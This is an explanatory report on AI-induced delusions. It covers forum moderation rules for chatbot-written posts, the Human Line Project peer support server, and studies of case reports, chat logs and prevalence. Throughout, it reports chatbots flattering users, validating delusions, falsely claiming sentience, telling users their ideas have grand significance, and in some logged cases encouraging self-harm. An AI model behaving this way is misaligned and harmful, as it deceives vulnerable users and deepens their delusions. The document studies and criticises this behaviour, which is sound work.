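The first step is also less reliable than it looks. One commenter tried it on a deliberately "crank-flavored" essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the commenter's own opinion. Another reader asked GPT-5 Pro to compare a very long AI-written text with several well-known essays, and it ranked the AI text first, although a different prompt got the same text classified as the work of a crank. After trying the prompt on more cases, eggsyntax also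 found Gemini too ready to flatter and planned to stop recommending it. These models are now more than a year old, but the results suggest that anyone using the check should try several models and treat praise as much weaker evidence than a specific error that a model points out.

Some users have tried something similar on their own. A commenter on Mills's post described passing text between several chatbots with instructions not to flatter. The commenter had assumed that this took care of sycophancy but had come to doubt it. A second chatbot helps only if neither the wording nor the earlier chats reveal what the user hopes for.

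Others criticised the second step as a schoolbook version of science, because researchers also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones. One of them worried that newcomers would feel the standards existed just to defeat them, and suggested asking newcomers whether they knew the current state of the field. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that any exception would become a "way-too-tempting escape hatch". For redirection, eggsyntax is probably right, because a person alone with a chatbot may have nobody else to explain the exceptions, while a working scientist has colleagues who can.

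Neither post tells readers where to get professional help. Both were written for people with mistaken ideas, but some of those people will also have stopped sleeping or be thinking about suicide. A moderator who sends only these posts to someone in that state has left out the most important link, one to professional help.

### When some of the discoveries are real

Moderators can no longer safely reject, almost on sight, a claim to have solved a famous mathematical problem with a chatbot, as they could in 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The following month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic's chatbot Claude found the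 proof with Alpöge's guidance, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

Most newcomers who announce a breakthrough are still wrong. The successes came from AI companies, and in Alpöge's case from an expert who could judge the work. But moderators can no longer truthfully reject a post by saying "AI can't do that." The poster can refute that claim with a news story, and may then ignore the rest of the moderator's reply. A sycophantic chatbot can also cite these real successes when a user begins to doubt their own breakthrough.

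Mathematics, at least, has a better test than plausibility. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This fills a gap in the reality check, because eggsyntax admitted that the second step "doesn't quite apply" to pure mathematics. A moderator can now ask the author for a proof that passes the checker, without following the argument or guessing at the author's state of mind.

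Someone still has to read what the file proves. A chatbot could write a valid proof of an easier statement and label it with the name of a famous problem, or include the conclusion among the proof's assumptions. One commenter on Mills's post had met a person whose chatbot supplied correct mathematics and working code about patterns in the digits of pi, but the results did not have the significance the chatbot claimed. A proof checker would not catch this kind of error.

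Tests are less decisive outside mathematics. Another commenter noted that anyone who claims to have a faster sorting algorithm can time it. No computer check can establish that a chatbot has awakened or chosen its user for a mission. Moderators also have more trouble with claims that sound reasonable. By early 2026, Raemon was seeing newcomers who had spent months on plausible-looking machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

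### Separate places and rules about AI text

Forums about physics and space receive many theories written with AI. In a thread on Space.com's forum called *Can LLM's theories be banned?*, a moderator declined to ban them outright, saying that AI can help people summarise or clarify. The moderator said that users should contribute something they wrote and understand themselves, and that the team removes posts when necessary. A member who had posted their own theory invited sceptics to paste it into a chatbot and ask whether its author was crazy, which is roughly eggsyntax's first step without any of the precautions.

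The Space.com rule sensibly depends on whether the author understands the post. A moderator can check this by asking the author a question, such as what units a quantity has. But asking takes time and some knowledge of physics, and the author can have the chatbot answer.

Forums can also give the material its own space. Reddit has r/LLMPhysics, a subreddit for physics done with chatbots, and a LessWrong user proposed a separate website where the moderators could send people whose chatbots had written messages to the world. Raemon thought the idea plausible but guessed that these people would reinforce each other's misunderstandings. That worry seems justified, given how personas affirm one another in AI-sentience communities. A separate space can avoid this if people who know the subject read the posts and reply, but they have little reason to do so.

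In November 2025, SocArXiv, a site where social scientists share papers before journals publish them, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the aim was to relieve moderators and encourage authors to find other outlets. The pause gave staff time to write a policy, but it also turned away researchers who had done nothing wrong.

Other forums regulate the text itself. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text and required established users to add significant value to anything an AI produced and vouch for all of it. It also let an AI agent publish without a human partner if the agent had little-known information that could substantially improve humanity's future. LessWrong meant this exception for unusual future systems, and said it was more likely to apply to an AI that was the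 only copy of itself. Unfortunately, an "awakened" persona may tell its user something close to that. By 2026, Raemon was hearing from newcomers who said Claude urgently needed their help to reach its creators. They seemed to be trying to do the right thing in a strange situation, and Raemon felt worse about simply telling them not to post.

The site revised its rules in March 2026 with *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put AI-written text in labelled blocks, and software rejects posts if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI-text detector. The main reason given is that readers treat writing as testimony about what its author thinks, which AI text doesn't provide. Some established users objected. One, who dictates drafts and has an AI tidy them before editing the result, feared having to label work that was substantially their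 own. The moderators replied that light editing was fine.

The EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, chose a milder rule. In May 2026, it first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some people disclosed trivial uses, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note that they had edited it heavily. In July, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) replaced disclosure with automatic labels ranging from partly to almost entirely AI-written. Readers can decide for themselves, although moderators also move weak posts off the front page.

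Both rules let moderators act without diagnosing anyone. The LessWrong rule may also push people to explain their idea in their own words, as Mills recommends, and some will find that they can't. But a detector can't tell a delusion from a routine essay that a chatbot polished, and someone who writes out a false belief by hand will pass. A label on the EA Forum warns other readers but doesn't help the author.

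### Does explaining a removal change what people do?

Evidence about ordinary rule-breaking on Reddit is fairly encouraging. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts and found that explaining a removal reduced the odds that moderators would remove the same user's later posts. Explanations from humans did not work significantly better than those from bots. A companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), found that people who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to post again.

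The benefits may be narrow, however. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examined ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Removing a comment reduced immediate rule-breaking, but the researchers found no evidence that it caused other improvements.

How moderators explain a removal also seems to matter. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation messages on Reddit. They counted users who posted far less afterwards as censoring themselves, users whose posts moderators kept removing as resisting, and the rest as complying. Messages from bots were associated with the most compliance, and messages from shared moderator accounts, which hide who is writing, with the most self-censorship. Longer messages were associated with more resistance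 when the complaint was about the quality of a post, and this association was about four times as steep as it was for problems with a user's account. Messages that explained causes and reasons were associated with less resistance.

This supports something like LessWrong's practice of giving a short reason and offering longer reading to those who want it. But the study cannot show that length causes resistance, because moderators may write more to people who are already arguing. Also, over half the bot messages were about account problems, such as an account being too new, which give users little to resist. Zhou and colleagues did find, however, that bots had an advantage across types of violation.

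None of these studies measured beliefs. A person who still has an AI delusion but learns to write posts that pass review would count as complying, while someone who recovers and loses interest in the forum would count as censoring themselves. The research is therefore much better evidence that explanations keep rule-breaking posts off a forum than that they help anyone recover from a delusion.

Explanations may also influence bystanders. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) found that users who saw moderators explain a removal to someone else posted more afterwards. A study of about 10,000 Reddit users, described by the University of Florida, found that people seemed to learn from the removal of others' posts as well as their own. These findings partly support LessWrong's public list, if newcomers look at it before they post.

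The strongest experimental evidence is about advice given before a post is removed. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) randomly assigned 97,616 people in 33 subreddits to see, or not see, guidance about the rules while drafting a post. Successful contributions rose most in subreddits that had relied heavily on automatic removal or that set up many guidance rules. The number of posts removed by moderators did not change significantly. A forum could show newcomers the reality check in the same way, while they are writing and before they get a rejection they might resent. The EA Forum already lets authors see how its detector will label a draft before they publish it.

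## How does a peer support group for AI delusions work?

The Human Line Project, an organisation in Quebec, runs a private Discord server specifically for people who have had AI delusions and for their friends and relatives. Such delusions also came up on LessWrong and r/accelerate, but those forums are about other subjects. The server offers peer support, meaning help from people who have been through the same thing, and not professional treatment. Almost everything known about how it works comes from journalists' interviews with its founder, moderators and members.

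### From Reddit messages to a Discord server

Etienne Brisson was a 25-year-old business coach in March 2025, when a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson looked for help and found very little. He then wrote two questionnaires, one for people who had been through something similar and one for their friends and relatives, and sent them to more than 100 people who had posted publicly about such experiences, mostly on Reddit (Patriquin, 2025, *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*).

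Brisson messaged about 25 people in the first week and got around 10 replies, six of which involved a death or a hospital stay, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). People with a terrible story have more reason to answer a stranger's questionnaire, so the replies are a poor guide to how often these episodes end that badly. But they convinced Brisson that his family was not alone.

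Human Line seems to be older than its support group. Patriquin dates the organisation's launch to the end of March 2025, and CBS News to April. But one of the first four people in the support chat was Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT had credited with a formula that would break the internet. His delusion began in May and lasted about three weeks, so the chat is very unlikely to have started before the end of that month. Until then, Human Line was probably more a way of collecting stories than a place where people helped each other.

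Another of the original four, who uses the pseudonym Dex, went to Reddit for an explanation after discovering that his wife was talking to what she believed were spiritual beings inside ChatGPT. The group began as a Reddit chat and moved to Discord when the chat became unwieldy.

The group had about two dozen active members in July 2025 and nearly 200 by November, according to Harrison Dupré in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. Later counts differ. CBS News, reporting after April 2026, counted more than 300 members worldwide across the group for people who had delusions and another for friends and relatives. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, also published after April 2026, gives about 400. Membership may have grown further, or The Hustle may have confused it with the number of people who had contacted Brisson with their stories, which CBS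 News puts at more than 400.

Membership only roughly indicates how many people the group is helping. The Hustle reports that only about 20 people attend its meetings each week. Some of the others presumably use the text channels, and some may have stopped visiting. The members also include a handful of mental health professionals and AI researchers.

### Finding people and deciding whom to admit

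Human Line's staff and volunteers have continued to search Reddit and other forums for accounts of harm and to send questionnaires to the people who wrote them. They may never see a post that a moderator removes within minutes. Forums could mention Human Line in their removal messages so that the people who wrote these posts can find it, although the group is not set up for people who are still certain of their beliefs.

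Other members come to the group through news coverage. Chad Nicholls contacted Brooks after seeing him on television. James, a moderator who goes by his middle name, was still trying to rescue a chatbot he thought was alive when he found the group through a New York Times article about Brooks.

Moderators now meet prospective members on a video call before letting them onto the server. Joining was easier at first, and Harrison Dupré reports several incidents in which people in crisis joined and posted long, often chatbot-written messages about their delusions, or argued with other members about why their beliefs were real. The Hustle reports that defenders of AI also trolled early versions of the group.

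A call is a sensible answer to all of these problems. Newcomers have to speak without pasting in a chatbot's words, and trolls have to talk to someone. Moderators also learn far more from a conversation than r/accelerate's moderators could from a single post. Keeping the arguments out probably matters most, because some members have only just stopped believing very similar claims, and a confident stranger with pages of chatbot text might draw them back in.

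The call also takes volunteers' time and keeps out some of the people in the greatest trouble. Someone who believes they are under surveillance may refuse to join a video call with strangers. It isn't publicly known how moderators decide whom to admit or how many people they turn away. They don't seem to require full recovery, since Brooks says some people join while still "half in it".

New members then write an introduction that explains who they are and why they have come. Moderators say the introductions quickly show people that their story is one of many. Nicholls says ChatGPT told him he was the only person qualified to make certain discoveries. Such a claim is harder to believe after reading introductions from other people whose chatbots told them much the same. Some newcomers read introductions for days before they say anything, or listen to a meeting with their camera and microphone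 off.

Similar stories can also have the opposite effect. In AI-sentience communities, users notice that other people's chatbots sound like their own, and some take this as evidence that the chatbots are conscious. The effect probably depends on who tells the stories. On Human Line's server, newcomers read them from people who once held similar beliefs and have changed their minds.

### Separate channels for friends and relatives

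People who have recently come out of a delusion, whom group members call "spiralers", often want to talk about it in detail. They may discuss whether the chatbot was sentient, what their project was supposed to achieve and what the new words meant. Many find these conversations cathartic.

Relatives can find the same conversations very upsetting. Many are still dealing with someone who fully believes the delusion, and some have a partner or child who is missing, in jail or homeless, so moderators gave friends and family their own channel. Dex, who is going through a divorce, told Harrison Dupré that the channel protects them from people who are "maybe still somewhat believing". He told Michigan Public that the hardest person to deal with is someone who has come out of the delusion but still speaks of their chatbot with reverence.

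The channel also gives relatives a place to talk about a problem that may last for months. Marie, whose mother has developed a close relationship with a chatbot, told Michigan Public that she no longer has to wonder whether her husband or friends are tired of hearing about it.

The separation is only partial. As of November 2025, each side had its own weekly video call, but there was also a general call, and most channels were open to everyone. Moderators want some contact because they think each side benefits. James said that people who are recovering see from relatives' stories where a delusion leads if they don't stop. Relatives can learn what made the delusion so attractive. This isn't always comforting. Dex said that hearing how important and listened-to people had felt made him wonder whether he had failed to make his wife feel that way.

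A relative in distress has less to gain from this contact than someone who is still half-convinced, and may find it far more painful, so it seems right that relatives can choose how much of it to have. CBS News describes two groups rather than two sets of channels. Moderators may have separated them further since then, or the reporter may have described the same arrangement differently.

### Calls, relapses and life away from the chatbot

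The Hustle reports four video meetings a week and compares them to those of Alcoholics Anonymous. Between meetings, members are online at all hours. This deliberately imitates the way people use a chatbot, so someone tempted to go back to it at three in the morning has somebody else to write to.

Like a chatbot, the server can be available at any time, but James values the conversations there because people disagree with him and don't always answer immediately. He found this hard at first, after months with a chatbot that agreed with everything.

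Some members relapse. Brooks described people who join, go back to their delusion and return to the group within three days. When someone disappears, the moderators all follow up to make sure the person knows they can come back, and Brooks says people often return after a week or 10 days.

Following up makes sense if a delusion can still appeal to people who no longer believe it. Brisson told The Hustle that his relative, who is recovering and knows the chatbot was not sentient, still seems to feel "some craving, or some wish that it was real". Shame could also keep people from returning unless someone invites them. But the moderators have given no figures for how many people relapse or never come back.

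Much of the server's activity has nothing to do with AI. Members share music and photos of their pets and meals, remind one another to go to the gym, and meet every week to make art. The server's logo shows a green garden as a reminder to "touch grass". Strangers have used the same phrase to insult people with AI companions, but it is presumably easier to take from someone who has been through a delusion too.

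These activities address the loneliness that might otherwise send someone back to a chatbot. At first, members spent much of their time studying chatbot transcripts and learning how language models work. That may have helped them understand what had happened, but it also kept their attention on the chatbot. Michigan Public reports that the main focus is now peer support.

### Whom can the moderators help?

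Brisson and Brooks say they have had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt their beliefs. Brisson compares the situation to an abusive relationship, because people don't want to admit they have been manipulated. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that he gets as many emails from people who insist they were never delusional as from people like Nicholls. The group can do little for people who are still certain, who may need help the most.

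Moderators say that delusions about mathematics or science can be very convincing but can sometimes be proved wrong. They find spiritual, religious and conspiratorial delusions harder to deal with. Brooks pointed out that religion is already a matter of personal belief, and asked, "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" He has also seen people who no longer need ChatGPT because they see their delusion in everything.

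This fits LessWrong's experience, since its reality check works only for ideas that lead to a testable prediction. But it is an impression, and the moderators have not published counts of how many people recovered from each kind of delusion. Brooks's delusion was mathematical, so he may also be better at helping people whose experience resembles his. Dex, whose wife has a spiritual delusion, is still looking for a way to get through to her.

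Brooks has since described another kind of delusion, which The Hustle calls "persecutorial", in which a chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict. Psychiatrists normally use "persecutory" for a belief that other people intend to harm the person. A chatbot that flatters someone during a quarrel with their sister could lead to such a belief, but often it will only make the quarrel worse, so some people in this category may have no delusion at all.

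Members use LEAP, a method also used with other forms of psychosis, to talk to people who still partly believe their delusions. It involves empathising with the person and looking for points of agreement, instead of starting by arguing about whether the belief is true.

The moderators say the group does not replace therapy. Human Line refers people to counselling services, and one moderator, Micky Small, used to be a counsellor for the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, according to Longmore in *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*. But the group relies mainly on its members' own experience, which can't solve every problem. One mother told Harrison Dupré about nights when she sat at the top of the stairs while her son, who was addicted to methamphetamine and consumed by ChatGPT, screamed in the basement. Dex kept her company by text. The mother also texted suicide hotlines, because a volunteer far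 away could not assess her son or keep either of them safe.

The work may be hard on the volunteers too. Several moderators are still recovering from a delusion, and they spend their time with people describing something very similar. Adam Thomas, who lived in a van for a time while following what he believed was an inner compass, told Longmore that it "freaks me out" to see other members doing what he was doing six months earlier.

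All the evidence that the group succeeds comes from its own members and moderators, and there is no comparison group. They told Harrison Dupré that they had helped several people who were close to a breakdown avoid one. This is a modest claim for a group of nearly 200 and may well be true. But if the group does best with people who already have doubts, some of them would probably have recovered without it. People who found the group useless are also less likely to stay and give interviews.

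In March 2026, Patriquin wrote in *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds* that Human Line had "helped treat" 357 people since its founding. The group doesn't provide treatment, and the figure doesn't show how many of those people got better. Members' testimony is much stronger evidence that the group eases loneliness and shame than that it ends delusions, because members are the best judges of whether they feel less alone.

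### Lawsuits, publicity and independence

Human Line has also been involved in campaigning and litigation from early on. Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction was "this is the next mass tort". A mass tort is a large set of claims from people who say the same product or event harmed them. In March 2025, before the support chat existed, he contacted Meetali Jain, a lawyer who directs the Tech Justice Law Project in Washington, D.C. Human Line later referred Brooks and others to Jain and a colleague.

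On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California state courts, including one on behalf of Brooks. Four of the seven involve suicide, according to Longmore. Jain called for accountability and regulation in a Tech Justice Law Project press release, saying "the time for OpenAI regulating itself is over". OpenAI told NPR the cases were "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

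Brisson's aim is similar to Jain's. He told Longmore that litigation is "probably the only way to get change", because he doesn't expect AI companies to regulate themselves. Human Line has also talked to lawmakers in Canada and the United States. Brisson has presented its work at Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*. The group also supplies cases to researchers, including for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

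Brooks combines these activities more than anyone else. He is suing OpenAI and is also Human Line's best-known public example. He became the group's first employee in September 2025, according to Patriquin, or in October, according to The Hustle. He oversees its moderators and helps bring in new members. His lawsuit depends on the claim that ChatGPT caused his breakdown, so someone with a legal stake in one explanation helps run the group where newcomers learn to make sense of their own experience.

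That explanation may be correct, and it may also help people recover. Someone who blames a manipulative product doesn't have to conclude that they are stupid or crazy, and Brisson thinks this relief from shame is one of the main things the group provides. But if members see the chatbot as the only cause, they may pay too little attention to drug use, lack of sleep or an underlying illness. Members also read one another's introductions, so their accounts may become more alike and less independent over time.

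Another risk of referrals to lawyers and journalists is that a newcomer who is ashamed and grateful for help may find it hard to refuse when a moderator suggests telling their story. Michigan Public reports that moderators invited researchers and the media to connect with members who wanted to share their experiences, so participation was at least meant to be voluntary. The publicity has also helped bring people like Nicholls and James to the group, so the campaigning is hard to separate from the support.

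Human Line doesn't appear to depend on outside money so far. Brisson and the vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, had put in $65,000 of their savings by November 2025 and expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. Brisson later told The Hustle that he could keep the project going for about another 18 months before it would need new revenue. Taking money from law firms would worsen the group's existing conflict of interest, and taking it from AI companies would create a different one.

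The lawsuits are a good reason to be careful about what the group's members say causes AI delusions, but much less of a reason to doubt what the moderators say about running the server. Damages don't depend on details such as whether relatives have their own channel, and the moderators have been fairly open about the early incidents that led to their rules.

### Other groups, and people outside North America

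Paul Hebert, who has worked in the technology industry for 30 years, launched a second organisation, the AI Recovery Collective, in December 2025 after what he describes as a severe AI-induced crisis earlier that year. In a press release, *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm* (2025), the collective promises peer support and clinical resources. Human Line had already been running for months, but it was founded by a relative rather than a survivor, which may be why the collective calls itself the first "survivor-led" organisation. The launch coincided with the release of Hebert's book about his recovery, so the announcement also promoted the book. There seems to be no independent account of how many people have joined the collective or how it supports them.

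Human Line has members around the world, but most of the people it hears from seem to be in North America. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports from the group's web form, of which 127 came from North America, 26 from Europe and 11 from all other continents together. There appears to be no well-documented peer support group for AI delusions based outside North America. Someone in Poland or Kenya can join a Discord server, but moderators in Ontario are unlikely to know the local crisis services, and meetings may take place in the middle of the night.

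Britain has online peer groups for people who hear voices. *It Was Like a Little Family* (Sears, 2026) reports on a UK study which found that such groups reduced isolation and helped people imagine a more hopeful future and develop more positive relationships with their voices. An AI delusion group could reasonably hope to achieve the first two. But Human Line is not trying to encourage a more positive relationship with the chatbot, and Dex finds affectionate talk about a chatbot the most difficult thing on the server. People who hear voices often cannot make them stop and may have to find a way to live with them, whereas someone with an AI delusion can at least close the app.

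## What do the collected cases show, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers who wanted to study AI delusions in 2025 had few patients to work with, and psychiatrists were only beginning to publish individual cases. Late that year, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support group, had far more material, with 237 responses to its web form between August 2025 and February 2026. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that Olsen and colleagues searched a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Researchers therefore turned to support groups, whose members supplied much of the detailed evidence.

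Press accounts of Human Line's first replies show how uncertain such data can be. In Michigan Public's account, Brisson presents the six deaths or hospital stays as facts, while The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, calls them claims. Ten replies would be a 40% response rate if Brisson had messaged 25 people by then, but 10% or less if he had already messaged the 100 or more that Patriquin gives. Either way, nobody knows what happened to the people who didn't answer.

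### What 185 people reported

Morrin and colleagues removed duplicates and responses with too little detail from the web-form data, leaving 185 reports. Of these, 95 came from people who said a chatbot had harmed their own mental health, and 90 came from others, mostly relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience recorded the symptoms and events clearly mentioned in each report, and Morrin settled their disagreements.

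The researchers found delusions in 102 reports (55%). The belief that AI is conscious appeared in 46% of those, followed by religious themes (18%), mystical ideas about technology (17%) and scientific discoveries (16%). Grandiose beliefs (57%) were more common than persecutory ones (34%). In about half, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Across all 185 reports, 105 mentioned isolation, 61 a relationship breakdown, 39 a hospital admission and 31 a lost job. Four of the second-hand reports described a suicide.

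The raters agreed only moderately on which reports described a delusion (a kappa score of 0.52, almost the same as in Mehta and colleagues' study). A few paragraphs written months later often don't show how firmly someone held a belief.

First-hand and second-hand reports also differ so much that averages across them can mislead:

| Clearly mentioned in the report | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
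|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Belief that AI is conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Recovery | 8% | 0% |

People who have lost insight, meaning they cannot recognise that they are ill, are unlikely to fill in a form about harm from a chatbot, so the first-hand reports probably underrepresent them. Relatives may write only once things have become severe. The relatives' form also asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had said the AI was conscious or alive, which makes relatives more likely to mention both.

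The same form had no question about earlier diagnoses. The combined figure of 32% with a previous mental illness is therefore almost certainly too low, and the 55% in first-hand reports is a better guide. This counts against the idea that nearly everyone in the sample had been well before using a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues suspected a new mental illness in 45% of cases, but their raters agreed poorly on this question (0.35).

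Eight reports mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, but most of the rest gave no clear outcome, so the table does not show that recovery is rare.

In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. This fits the theory that the GPT-4o updates made things worse, but growth in chatbot use could also explain it. The timing of the form could too, because it opened in August 2025 and people with recent episodes were probably the most likely to respond.

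### What the chat logs add

Transcripts preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of them recruited through Human Line. Journalists had referred some of the users after checking the real-world events described in their chats. Mehta and colleagues appear to have studied the same 19 people.

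Moore and colleagues defined 28 behaviours and had a language model check every message for them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and in 37.5% it told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. Every user at some point wrote as if the chatbot were conscious. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

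The researchers also examined which behaviours were associated with longer conversations. For each message, they estimated how many more would follow, allowing for its relative position in the conversation. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

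This calculation shows that romantic messages are concentrated in long conversations, but it can't show whether they keep people chatting. If a conversation has N messages and one of them comes a fraction p of the way through, then N(1 − p) messages remain. Once the analysis allows for p, the number remaining depends only on N, the length of the whole conversation. Romantic replies may prolong a conversation, or people who are already absorbed in one may be more likely to declare their love.

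The labels also vary in quality. On a sample of 560 messages, the language model matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time, but its agreement with them on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance (0.08). That behaviour's association with long conversations, one of the seven strongest, therefore deserves little weight.

Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. It puts the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. It gives the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts as both 17% and a third, and the number of users who expressed romantic interest as both 15 and all 19. Sycophancy was very common by either figure, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

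A bigger limitation is that Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion. They had no transcripts from heavy users who stayed well, so they could not tell whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic or behaved the same way with many other people. They therefore describe their list of behaviours as a way to characterise these conversations, and warn against using it to identify delusional ones.

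### What people say afterwards

Interviews can reveal parts of an episode that never appeared in the chat. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Participants often started with practical tasks, such as coding or creative work, and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on large theories. Several came to see the chatbot as sentient. Some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or tried to obtain patents, and people lost sleep and money.

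A poster about the study, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, adds that participants had rejected concerns from family members and others around them. One had asked the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Another did not intend to give up chatbots, being "too productive with them". These details suggest that a relative's worry alone may not be enough to help someone, and that some people keep using chatbots after they recover.

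All nine participants came from one online community for people with such experiences, so their accounts may not be independent. The researchers had recruited 15 people by April 2026, but the published findings cover the first nine. Moore and colleagues mention parallel interviews with many of their own participants, whose accounts matched their logs. Those interviews seem to be from this study. If so, they help confirm that people remembered the chats accurately but add few new cases.

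### How common are AI delusions?

None of these three studies can answer this, because nobody knows how many people could have come forward and didn't. Other researchers have started from a known total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and academics including one at the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The search of patient records at Vanderbilt, which Psychiatric News reported in October 2026, started from everyone who had received mental health care there. Their results look comparable but count different things:

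| Source | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users active in a week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which the user appears to have adopted a distorted view | 0.048% |
| Vanderbilt | Mental health patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 0.013% |

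Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics points out that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's 0.07% of that number is 560,000 people in a week.

OpenAI's estimate does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of the users it counts would have been ill anyway. Someone with schizophrenia who describes hearing voices could be counted even if ChatGPT gave them sensible advice. To show harm, OpenAI would need to show that signs of psychosis or mania become more common after people start using ChatGPT, or are more common with one model than with another. Its estimate includes neither comparison.

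False alarms could also account for much of the total. OpenAI warns that even an accurate test for something rare may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. OpenAI did not publish the error rate, and it said its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

The figure could also leave out many of the people described on Reddit. The 0.07% refers to possible emergencies, and OpenAI treats "isolated delusions" as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, so a person who calmly believes they have discovered a new law of physics might not count. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because the same people may show signs for many weeks.

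Unlike OpenAI, which measured users, Sharma and colleagues measured conversations. They had Claude rate chats from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's view of reality. The most severe rating covered replies that confirmed a delusion, but also replies that contained made-up information. About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) received it. In about 720, the user also appeared to have taken on a distorted view. The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, since OpenAI's figure is a share of users.

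Many of the distortions Sharma and colleagues found are also much more ordinary than delusions. They were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which can include a confident but baseless reply about an ex-partner. Other conversations closely resembled the reported cases. In these, Claude agreed with users that they were prophets or targets of organised surveillance.

These rates are also rough. Over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale. The analysis also treated each conversation separately, so it would miss a delusion that built up over many conversations. And the researchers expect rates to vary a lot between chatbots, so we can infer little about ChatGPT from Claude's figures.

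The Vanderbilt study, by Zachary Bergson and colleagues in JAMA Psychiatry, has the strictest definition. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, it identified 28 with psychosis linked to chatbot use, or about one in 7,700. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) adds that the team selected 187 episodes mentioning AI use from the records of 73 people. The count probably misses people whose doctors never asked about chatbots, and few patients could have been using one when the study period began.

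Bergson's team identified another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Of the people with chatbot-linked psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first episode, compared with 8 (29%) of this other group. The difference is suggestive, but it amounts to only nine people.

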